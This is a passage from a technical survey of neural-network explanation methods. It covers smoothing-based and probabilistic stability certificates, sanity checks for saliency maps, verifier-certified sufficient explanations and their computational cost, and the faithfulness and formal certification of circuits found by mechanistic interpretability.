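Yeh and colleagues proved that averaging can lower infidelity as well. Their proof mainly assumes that the network's responses vary much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's errors do. They express this with a constant C₁, and their bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2√C₁). The printed theorem allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but it needs C₁ < ¼, because the factor is negative above ¼ and infidelity cannot be negative. Users cannot easily check C₁, since it is a maximum over all inputs.

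Their measurements on ImageNet photographs agree with the theorem's conclusion. Every score in the table includes the input's distance from the baseline as a factor.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 |
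| Guided backpropagation, averaged | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Scores that minimise infidelity for square patches | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Averaging at least halved max-sensitivity without increasing infidelity, except on CIFAR-10, where it did not lower the gradient's max-sensitivity. The scores with the lowest infidelity were also the least stable, so a user who chose among these methods by stability alone would have rejected them.

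None of these results gives an absolute limit on how far an explanation can move, but averaging the network's outputs instead of its explanations does. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value and the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the averaged network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ. Its Shapley values therefore change by at most 0.8d/σ.

For large images, this guarantee is still weak. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 1/255, the change is invisible, but the Euclidean distance between the two images is 1.52. With noise of σ = 0.5, which already obscures most of the picture, the bound is 2.4, above the trivial limit of 2. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require σ to be about twelve times the full range of brightness. The bound is informative for much smaller changes. At σ = 0.5, it is 0.08 when a single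 colour value changes by 0.05. In every case, the guarantee applies to the averaged network, not the original.

### Certificates for adding parts

Multiplicative smoothing, Xue and colleagues' method of averaging over masked copies, concerns a different kind of stability, which is whether the prediction stays the same when a user reveals more parts of a fixed input. Revealing one more part affects at most a fraction λ of the masked copies, because the others drop that part anyway, so revealing r parts changes each class probability by at most λr. The leading class's probability p₁ may fall by λr while the runner-up's probability p₂ rises by the same amount, so the certified radius is (p₁ − p₂)/(2λ).

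This proof works for any classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, even if the random decisions to keep different parts are not independent. Xue and colleagues therefore generate all the decisions from one random number, so that only 64 different masks can occur. Running the network on all 64 gives the exact averaged output.

This lowers accuracy. Jin and colleagues measured the drop in an earlier draft for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet and for the language model RoBERTa, which sorted tweets into four emotions.

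| Fraction of parts kept, λ | Most parts a certificate can cover | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original network) | 0 | 89% | 83% |
| ½ | 1 | 81% | 73% |
| ¼ | 2 | 66% | 40% |

Obtaining a guarantee about two patches of an image thus reduces accuracy by 23 percentage points. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs and describe the drop as small, although ResNet50 still lost much of its accuracy.

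The certificates are probably far from tight. When Xue and colleagues attacked the averaged classifiers directly, they often could not change the prediction without altering up to half of the image, although a failed attack does not prove that no smaller change would work.

The averaged network can also have different explanations from the original. Let u_S be the function that is 1 when all the inputs in S are present and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues show that averaging multiplies the weight of each u_S by λ to the power of the number of inputs in S. With λ = ½, the three-input example v = u₁ + u₂ − u₁₂ + u₁₃ becomes ½u₁ + ½u₂ − ¼u₁₂ + ¼u₁₃, and the Shapley values change from (1, ½, ½) to (½, ⅜, ⅛). Inputs 2 and 3 tie in the original network, but input 2 gets three times as much credit as input 3 in the averaged one, because input 3 matters only through its interaction with input 1.

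### Probabilistic certificates

Jin and colleagues certify the original network by weakening the claim. Their stability rate is the share of all ways of adding at most r parts that leave the prediction unchanged. A user can estimate this rate by sampling, and by Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples put the estimate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, 150 samples are enough. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network or of the input.

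The stability rate can distinguish explanations that look alike. In an example from DebugML's blog post *soft stability*, LIME and SHAP selected largely overlapping regions of the same image. Revealing up to two more patches left the prediction unchanged in 37% of cases for LIME and 76% for SHAP. Across ImageNet photographs, LIME and SHAP had higher rates than gradient-based methods, but the differences between methods were less clear on RoBERTa.

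Jin and colleagues call their certificates stronger than those from smoothing because theirs remain informative when a user adds many parts. But the guarantee is also weaker in one way, since a high rate describes typical additions and gives little protection against one chosen to cause trouble.

The same limit applies to the sampling test for "hard" stability, which requires that no addition to the explanation change the prediction. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, the theorem gives 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions would change it. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, and adding one particular other patch always changes the prediction. Of the 10,879 ways to add up to two patches, only 147 include that patch, and 22 random samples have a 74% chance of missing them all.

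For two patches, running the original network on all 10,879 selections would show whether any violation exists, without smoothing or sampling. For ten patches there are about 10¹⁵ selections, too many to run, so ruling out every violation would require a proof.

An explanation can be stable in this sense without supporting the class the network predicts for the full image, because the rate compares each prediction with the one for the selected parts alone. If the network labels a photograph "sea turtle" but labels a selection of background patches "coral reef", and keeps that label as more patches appear, those patches are a highly stable explanation. Selecting the entire image is also perfectly stable, because there are no patches left to add.

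### Randomisation tests

Max-sensitivity has the same weakness. An explanation that returns the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, but gives no information about the network. Yeh and colleagues point this out and recommend lowering sensitivity only while infidelity stays acceptable.

An explanation method can respond to the image but not to the network, for example by tracing edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests to detect this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively across layers or in one layer at a time, and checks whether the explanations change. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights as it should. The second test compares explanations from the trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled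 labels. If the explanations look the same, they cannot reflect what the network learned.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts how guided backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heat maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Both had done well on other measures, so the result became a standard warning against judging explanations by their appearance.

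Later work showed that the test's result depends on how it is set up. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, attributes the apparent insensitivity of integrated gradients to choices in the comparison, but does not claim that the method is trustworthy. Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice. They randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new scores. For integrated gradients, it was 0.18 with signed scores and 0.61 with absolute values.

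The two networks' scores were therefore large in similar places but often had different signs. Some similarity is expected, because randomising only the last layer leaves the edge and texture detectors in earlier layers unchanged. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that when all layers could be randomised, every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to the change in weights.

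The test result also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their heat maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. Guided backpropagation also had lower infidelity than the gradient in the ImageNet measurements, although it violates the sensitivity axiom.

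Failing a randomisation test is thus weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared, and passing one is only weak evidence in its favour. A method could ignore the input and always return the same list of numbers, calculated from the network's weights. It would be perfectly stable, and its output would change whenever the weights did, so it would pass both of the tests that Adebayo and colleagues proposed. Its scores could still be wrong about every prediction. Deleting features and comparing the change in the network's output with the scores would reveal the errors.

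## Explanations certified by a verifier

The certificates for adding parts cover either an averaged network or a random sample of additions. A verifier proves or refutes a property over a whole region of inputs, so it can cover every case for the original network. The guarantee then doesn't depend on assumptions about the network's behaviour, such as diminishing returns or additivity.

### Removing features one at a time

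The region usually contains every input that differs from x by at most ε in each feature. A set S of features is a sufficient explanation if the prediction stays the same for every input in the region that matches x on S. The other features may take any values within ε of their original ones, so there is no baseline to choose. Unlike the global sufficient sets discussed earlier, S concerns one prediction and allows no exceptions.

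The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set. The standard search, remove-and-verify, starts with all features in S. For each feature in turn, the verifier checks whether S would still be sufficient without it. If so, the search permanently removes the feature; otherwise, the feature stays in S.

Suppose the three-input example predicts "yes" when f is at least 1.5, and let ε = 0.4. The output never falls when an input rises, so the worst case is when every free input is 0.6.

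| Inputs in S | Worst case | Output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2,3} | (0.6, 1, 1) | 1.6 | yes |
| {1,3} | (1, 0.6, 1) | 2 | yes |
| {1,2} | (1, 1, 0.6) | 1.6 | yes |
| {1} | (1, 0.6, 0.6) | 1.6 | yes |
| {2} | (0.6, 1, 0.6) | 1.2 | no |
| {3} | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | 1.2 | no |
| none | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.8 | no |

A search in the order 1, 2, 3 removes input 1, cannot remove 2 or 3, and returns {2,3}. This set is minimal because neither {2} nor {3} is sufficient. It is not the smallest, since a search in the order 3, 2, 1 returns {1}.

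One pass always gives a minimal set because sufficiency over a region, like global sufficiency, is monotone. If the search could not remove a feature when S was larger, it could not remove that feature from the final S either.

The order also matters for trained networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) explained a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. The explanations averaged 153 of the 784 pixels when the method started with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, and 231 when it went through the pixels in their stored order.

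### What the proofs cost

A fast verifier calculates bounds layer by layer, which can make them too loose. Suppose the network computes max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and only input 1 is free. Bounding the two terms separately gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 on the maximum, and so 1.2 on f. This is inconclusive because the threshold is 1.5.

An exact verifier then splits the problem according to the sign of the ReLU's input. If x₁ ≤ 1, the expression simplifies to x₂ = 1 and f is at least 1.6. If x₁ > 1, f is above 2. This proves that the prediction cannot change. But m such ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵐ cases, and verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

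Remove-and-verify needs about one such query per feature. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still, because it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Barceló and colleagues in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of questions about whether some choice works in every case that could follow. Here the choice is a set of at most k features, which must work for all permitted values of the other features. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always answer this question with polynomially many calls to a verifier.

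### Smaller networks and faster searches

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the computation by running most queries on a smaller network. They remove neurons that behave similarly within the region and add the range of those neurons' possible outputs to the next layer. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class still has the highest score in the worst case, S is also sufficient for the original network.

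If the check fails, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature stays in S. Otherwise, the method restores some neurons and checks again. For a traffic-sign classifier, a query took 1.9 seconds on average with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. A complete explanation took 2.8 hours instead of 6.5.

*FAME* frees many features at once. Checking each feature separately is not enough for this, because features that can vary alone may not be able to vary together, as with inputs 1 and 2 in the three-input example. *FAME* instead uses a linear bound to calculate an upper limit on how far each feature could move the output towards another class. If the limits for a group add up to less than the prediction's guaranteed margin, the group can vary together.

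On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, this gave explanations of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an earlier tool, kept 338 features and took 185 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same task, however, *FAME* kept more features than VeriX+, 333 compared with 313. Because the linear bounds are loose, an explanation from *FAME* alone is minimal only relative to those bounds, and an exact verifier might remove more features.

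On larger networks, exact verifiers run out of time too. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) tests a seven-layer convolutional network with about 17 million weights and 230,000 ReLUs. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard search took four hours per MNIST image and kept 452 pixels. It kept all of them because the verifier timed out, without finding a counterexample for any. The explanations were sufficient but not proven minimal.

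De Palma and colleagues therefore let such unresolved pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Their method also reuses earlier results to speed up the search. It took 74 minutes per image and kept 457 pixels, finding counterexamples for 207 of them.

These counterexamples do not prove that a pixel is necessary, because they may also depend on changes to unresolved pixels. In the paper's example with nine features, the standard search proves that feature 8 can vary together with features 1 to 5. The new search keeps feature 8 in the explanation, although the formal definition requires that the verifier be unable to free any more features.

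The table gives average results for the two studies with the larger networks. In the first three rows, the times are limits at which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues stopped the search. Each of the last two rows is an average over only three images.

| Images | Weights in the network | ε | Pixels kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | 17 minutes |
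| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 17 million | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 million | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The largest networks also have the largest values of ε. Their developers trained them specifically to be provably robust, so these results do not apply to ordinary networks of the same size.

### Networks built to be explained

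A different architecture can make even the smallest explanation practical to compute. A neural additive model sums the outputs of separate small networks, each of which takes one feature as input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each feature's worst-case effect is then independent of the others.

Suppose the score is 1 above the decision threshold, and four features can lower it by at most 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three lowers it by at most 0.9, so the fourth feature alone is a sufficient explanation. A search that frees the fourth feature first cannot free any other, so it returns the other three as its explanation.

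The smallest explanation therefore comes from freeing the features with the smallest effects first. The verifier only has to bound the effects tightly enough to rank them, and a binary search then finds how many features can be free. On breast cancer data, this gave explanations of 4.0 features on average in 36 seconds. Remove-and-verify gave 16.3 features in 637 seconds, even when it started with the least sensitive features. On credit applications from the FICO HELOC dataset, the new method was slower (318 seconds against 250) but gave explanations of 5.6 features instead of 9.5.

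However, features in an additive model cannot interact, so no such model can represent the three-input example. Refaeli and colleagues allow components that depend on several features, but they prove that finding the smallest explanation is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, even if each component depends on at most a constant number of features.

One of their solutions is a stricter form of sufficiency, in which a free feature may take different values in different components. Suppose two components use feature 2, contributing −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so changing the feature does not change the prediction. But the stricter test adds the lowest contribution from each component, which gives −4, so the feature has to stay in the explanation. Explanations that pass this test are always sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary. They were smaller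 than those from both remove-and-verify searches on only four of nine tabular datasets.

The other solution limits the interactions to small groups of features that do not overlap. Each group then acts like a single feature of an additive model, and the method finds the smallest explanation in the ordinary sense. With ε = 0.1, its explanations were the smallest on average on all nine datasets, and it was the fastest method on seven. On HELOC, it kept 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two remove-and-verify searches.

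Larger components can improve predictions. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with two features per component to 93.0% with four, but the search for explanations became much harder to complete.

### What happens as ε grows

A set that is sufficient for one ε is sufficient for every smaller ε, so the smallest explanation can only stay the same size or grow as ε increases. In the three-input example, the minimal explanations are:

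| ε | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| up to 1/6 | the empty set |
| from 1/6 to 1/4 | {1}, {2} or {3} |
| from 1/4 to 1/2 | {1} or {2,3} |
| above 1/2 | {1,3} |

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST increased the average explanation size from 59 to 219 pixels and doubled the computation time. *FAME* describes explanation size as "inversely related" to ε, but its stated reason, that bounds loosen as ε grows, implies that explanations grow with it.

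If ε is small enough, no change within the region affects the prediction, and the smallest explanation is empty. A certified explanation shows which features must stay fixed to keep the prediction from changing within the region, so an empty one does not mean that the network ignored the image. *FAME* leaves images with empty explanations out of its averages.

The region can also be too small to matter. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the value of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The certificate then covers no 8-bit image except the original.

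Even the larger regions exclude most changes that people care about, such as a different background or an object that covers part of a traffic sign. Setting ε to 1 would include them, but the prediction would then have to stay the same for every possible pattern in the free pixels, so the explanation would probably include most of the image.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks round the result of every operation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how this rounding can put an input near a decision boundary on either side of it, depending on the software and the order of operations.

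In the 2026 competition, each counterexample was checked by running the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported it still received points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. These rules make the scoring reproducible, but they do not settle which answer is right when the network runs on other hardware.

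A user can reduce the risk by requiring the predicted class to win by more than the largest plausible rounding error. In the three-input example, the worst case for {1} is 0.1 above the threshold, far more than rounding could change.

The verifier itself may also contain mistakes. A counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but a proof that none exists has no equally simple check. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. The runner-up was Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

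### Anchors and other sampling methods

Anchors, a 2018 method, uses sampling instead of a proof. It looks for a set of features that preserves the prediction with high probability, for example 95%, when the other features vary according to a chosen distribution. The guarantee applies to that distribution, and because the method estimates the probability from samples, the guarantee itself holds only with high probability.

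In the three-input example with ε = 0.4, if we fix input 3 and draw the other two uniformly from the region, the prediction stays the same in about 95% of cases, but it changes at (0.6, 0.6, 1).

Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check explanations from Anchors on 100 images per dataset. Only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on traffic signs. Anchors took about a second or less per image, while their own method took 2 minutes to 2.8 hours.

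The guarantee Anchors gives allows exceptions, so these figures do not show that it was violated. A certificate also does not imply that a set would do well by the standard of Anchors. If the distribution replaces whole areas of an image, most of its samples lie far outside the certified region.

Sampling can miss failures even in one dimension. For the additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. A verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on HELOC.

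### What a sufficient set leaves out

Features outside a certified set can still be important. In the three-input example, {2,3} is a minimal explanation for ε = 0.4, yet it omits input 1, which has the highest Shapley value and is sufficient alone. Some certified explanations of traffic signs also omit the red ring around the sign. The certificate guarantees that small changes to the ring cannot alter the prediction while the chosen pixels stay fixed. The network may still use the ring, and checking whether it does requires a different test.

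Size is a further problem. An explanation that keeps 733 of 1,024 pixels rules out few theories about what the network responded to.

### How far certificates reach in 2026

The convolutional network with 17 million weights is the largest in these studies of certified explanations, and none of the studies explains a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Verifiers can handle some queries about larger networks. The 2026 competition included 18 queries about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and allowed an average of 20 minutes for each. An explanation could require one query for each of the network's 50,176 input pixels, which would take almost two years at that rate.

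Transformers are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, so they are not piecewise linear. The competition's two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and classify about 60% of images correctly. Verifiers must determine whether changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 can change a prediction.

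Better bounds are extending this range. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates the exact worst case of the softmax step for given limits on the attention scores. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest ε at which a transformer's prediction provably stays the same. Both papers concern robustness, which remove-and-verify would have to check once for each feature.

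Bassan and colleagues certified explanations for a small classifier of medical sentences in under a second. The network is not a transformer, and its input is 30 numbers that another model computes from each sentence. The explanations therefore identify which numbers, rather than which words, are sufficient, with about seven needed on average.

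## Guarantees for circuits inside a network

A certified set of inputs guarantees that a prediction stays the same within a region, but it doesn't show how the network computes that prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, look for circuits, which are subgraphs of the network thought to produce a given behaviour. A circuit's nodes can be neurons, image filters, attention heads (the units that move information between tokens in a transformer) or learned features.

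Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it and checking whether the network still shows the behaviour. This replacement, called patching, is masking applied inside the network, with the replacement values as the baseline.

The best-studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to a shop, and John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues, who identified the circuit, measured success by the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the two names. When they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages, 87% of this difference remained.

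### What the usual tests assume

The 87% is good evidence about GPT-2 only if the replacement values were reasonable. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in several ways. Patching single connections instead of whole nodes raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of average activations lowered it, as did patching at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the patched model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave a much higher score than calculating one percentage from results averaged across prompts.

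No replacement for a connection's activations is correct in general, so a circuit is defined only relative to the replacement chosen. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only a token's position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's activations with zeros destroys that information, so the connection belongs to the circuit. But activations from another prompt carry the same position information, so the connection doesn't belong to the circuit when they are the replacement.

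Patching can also change the output through a mechanism that the network never uses, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. Suppose activation a is 0 on one prompt and 1 on another, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The output equals activation b, which is 0 on both prompts. Patching from the second prompt into the first along only the diagonal direction between a and b changes the first prompt's activations from (0,0) to (½,½). The output becomes ½, a value that neither prompt produces without patching.

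A second assumption is that the tested prompts represent the rest. For the GPT-2 circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Discovery methods average their scores over a dataset, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes the model uses a single mechanism for every example, which the methods never test.

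The evidence against a single stable mechanism depends on the size of a circuit's components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components recur across a task's inputs, but removing them damages other tasks just as much. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across inputs.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) guards against one form of this instability. It runs discovery on random subsets of the dataset and abstains on components where the result is unclear. The remaining circuit provably stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. This certifies that the discovery procedure is stable, but it doesn't certify that the circuit agrees with the network.

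### Gradients in place of patching

Testing every component separately takes one run per component and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient. According to *AtP* (2024), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The estimate is accurate only if the output is nearly linear in the change. In the three-input example, moving x₃ from 1 to −1 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient predicts a drop of 2 because it doesn't account for the kink.

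*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for individual connections and found an R² of only 0.27. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest real effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of real effects. The corrected versions in the table add a term for the output's curvature, either once or in five smaller steps.

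| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

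The correction helps most where the gradient was already fairly accurate, and it barely helps with factual recall. Rank correlations between estimated and real effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. One GPT-2 attention head ranked seventh by real effect but 27th by gradient, so a circuit of the top 20 heads by gradient would leave it out.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of those layers was 2 to 66 times the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it, so a correction based on the component alone increased the error. They also prove a bound on the error left after their own correction, but it contains a constant that users can only estimate. With an estimated constant, the bound held for 82% of the GPT-2 cases and 95% of the Gemma-2-2B cases, so in practice it is a useful diagnostic but not a guarantee.

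Gradient estimates that are accurate on one model can be inaccurate on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), they had a correlation of 0.946 with real patching for the robot model GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for another, π0.5. A few real measurements may be enough to find the worst errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2.

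### Certifying agreement over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to replace some of these assumptions with proofs. They define two kinds of robustness, each with a tolerance δ:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's for every input in a region, with fixed replacement values outside the circuit. The region consists of all inputs within ε of some chosen examples.
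- A circuit is patching-robust if, on the chosen examples, its output stays within δ for all replacement values that the network itself produces on inputs in a region.

A network can compute the three-input example as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1). At (1,1,1), the first ReLU outputs 0, so a circuit that omits it and patches in 0 matches the network exactly. If every input can move by ε, then x₁ − x₂ can reach 2ε, and the circuit is wrong by up to 2ε. With δ = 0.1, the circuit is input-robust up to ε = 0.05. It is patching-robust up to the same ε, because the omitted ReLU takes values from 0 to 2ε in that region.

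A verifier normally checks one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both receive the same input, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives a varying input and passes its activations to the circuit's missing parts, while the circuit receives the fixed example. Checking both properties together takes three copies.

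The search applies remove-and-verify to parts of the network instead of to inputs. The comparison method also removes one part at a time but checks only the examples themselves. The table gives the results for input robustness, with zeros as replacement values. The TaxiNet network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images.

| Network | Parts | ε | δ | Robust circuits without a verifier | Average size without and with a verifier | Time with a verifier |
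|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 47% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 10% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All circuits found with the verifier are robust by construction. Of the circuits found without it, between 33% and 63% were robust to patching, depending on the network and on whether the replacement values were zeros or averages. These rates exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of the circuits for CIFAR-10. A few extra neurons or filters are thus often enough to turn a fragile circuit into a certified one, at least for small regions. When ε rose to 0.05 on MNIST, however, the certified circuits kept 29 of the 34 neurons.

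The certificates guarantee less than the word "circuit" suggests. Each covers only inputs close to three images from one class, so it does not show how the network recognises that class in general. For the image classifiers, the tolerance limits only the correct class's logit. A change of 2 in that logit can multiply the odds of the class by about 7, and a change of 5 by almost 150. The other logits can change freely, so a certified circuit may predict a different class.

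An alternative test on MNIST required the circuit to preserve at least half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up. Under this test, the search without a verifier kept 5.2 neurons on average instead of 12.6, and 73% of its circuits were robust. The 19% figure therefore reflects the choice of measure as well as the weakness of sampling.

### Four grades of minimality

A circuit is more informative if it contains no unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes, whose outputs are combined by XOR (1 if an odd number of them are 1). Node 1 outputs x₂, nodes 2 and 3 output x₁, nodes 4 and 5 output x₁ XOR x₂, and node 6 always outputs 0. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit must also output x₂ for all four inputs when the nodes outside it are set to 0.

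| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some part breaks the circuit | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {1,2,3} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit exists inside it | {2,4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists anywhere | {1} |

The paper gives {1,2,3,4,5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of those five nodes changes the output, so it is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example, because removing node 6 doesn't change the output.

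The example also shows how removing one part at a time can get stuck. Removing any single node from {1,2,3} makes the circuit unfaithful, but removing nodes 2 and 3 together keeps it faithful. This cannot happen if faithfulness is monotone, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One pass of removals then finds a subset-minimal circuit, as remove-and-verify does for inputs. Without monotonicity, repeated passes guarantee only local minimality.

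Monotonicity also supports a method that finds the smallest circuit by collecting blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, so no faithful circuit can be smaller than the smallest collection of parts that does this. If that collection is faithful, it is cardinally minimal.

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone under two conditions. First, the circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust, with a patching region that contains the input region. Second, the network's activations must be closed under concatenation, meaning that any values one group of parts takes on one input can occur together with any values another group takes on a different input.

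The second condition is an assumption that the experiments do not test. It fails for almost any network with successive layers because the first layer's activations determine the second's. Any activations of one layer can be combined with any activations of the other only if the second layer is constant throughout the region.

In another of the paper's examples, three units compute the terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. The third unit alone is both input-robust and patching-robust, because the first two receive values from the same other input and cancel. Adding the first unit breaks the circuit, because that unit then uses x while the second still uses the other input. A search that removes one unit at a time keeps all three. The blocking-set method also returns all three and would identify them as the smallest circuit, although the third unit is enough.

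In tests on 50 MNIST images, the searches found no circuit smaller than the blocking-set bound, and some circuits matched it. But the searches could have missed smaller circuits, as they do in this example. The certificate that a circuit agrees with the network doesn't depend on monotonicity, so it holds even where the claim of minimality fails.

### Compact proofs

A circuit certificate applies only to inputs near a few examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

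The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy but requires the most computation. A shorter proof uses the weighted average that attention takes to show that if the network is right on every sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, it is also right on sequences that mix several other values. This proof checks far fewer cases and still proves an accuracy of 95%.

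Still shorter proofs handle parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. If two terms depend on the same number y, bounding them separately allows y to have a different value in each term. No real input can produce this, so the resulting bound can be looser than necessary. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the second term's average for each y into the first term before bounding the two. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

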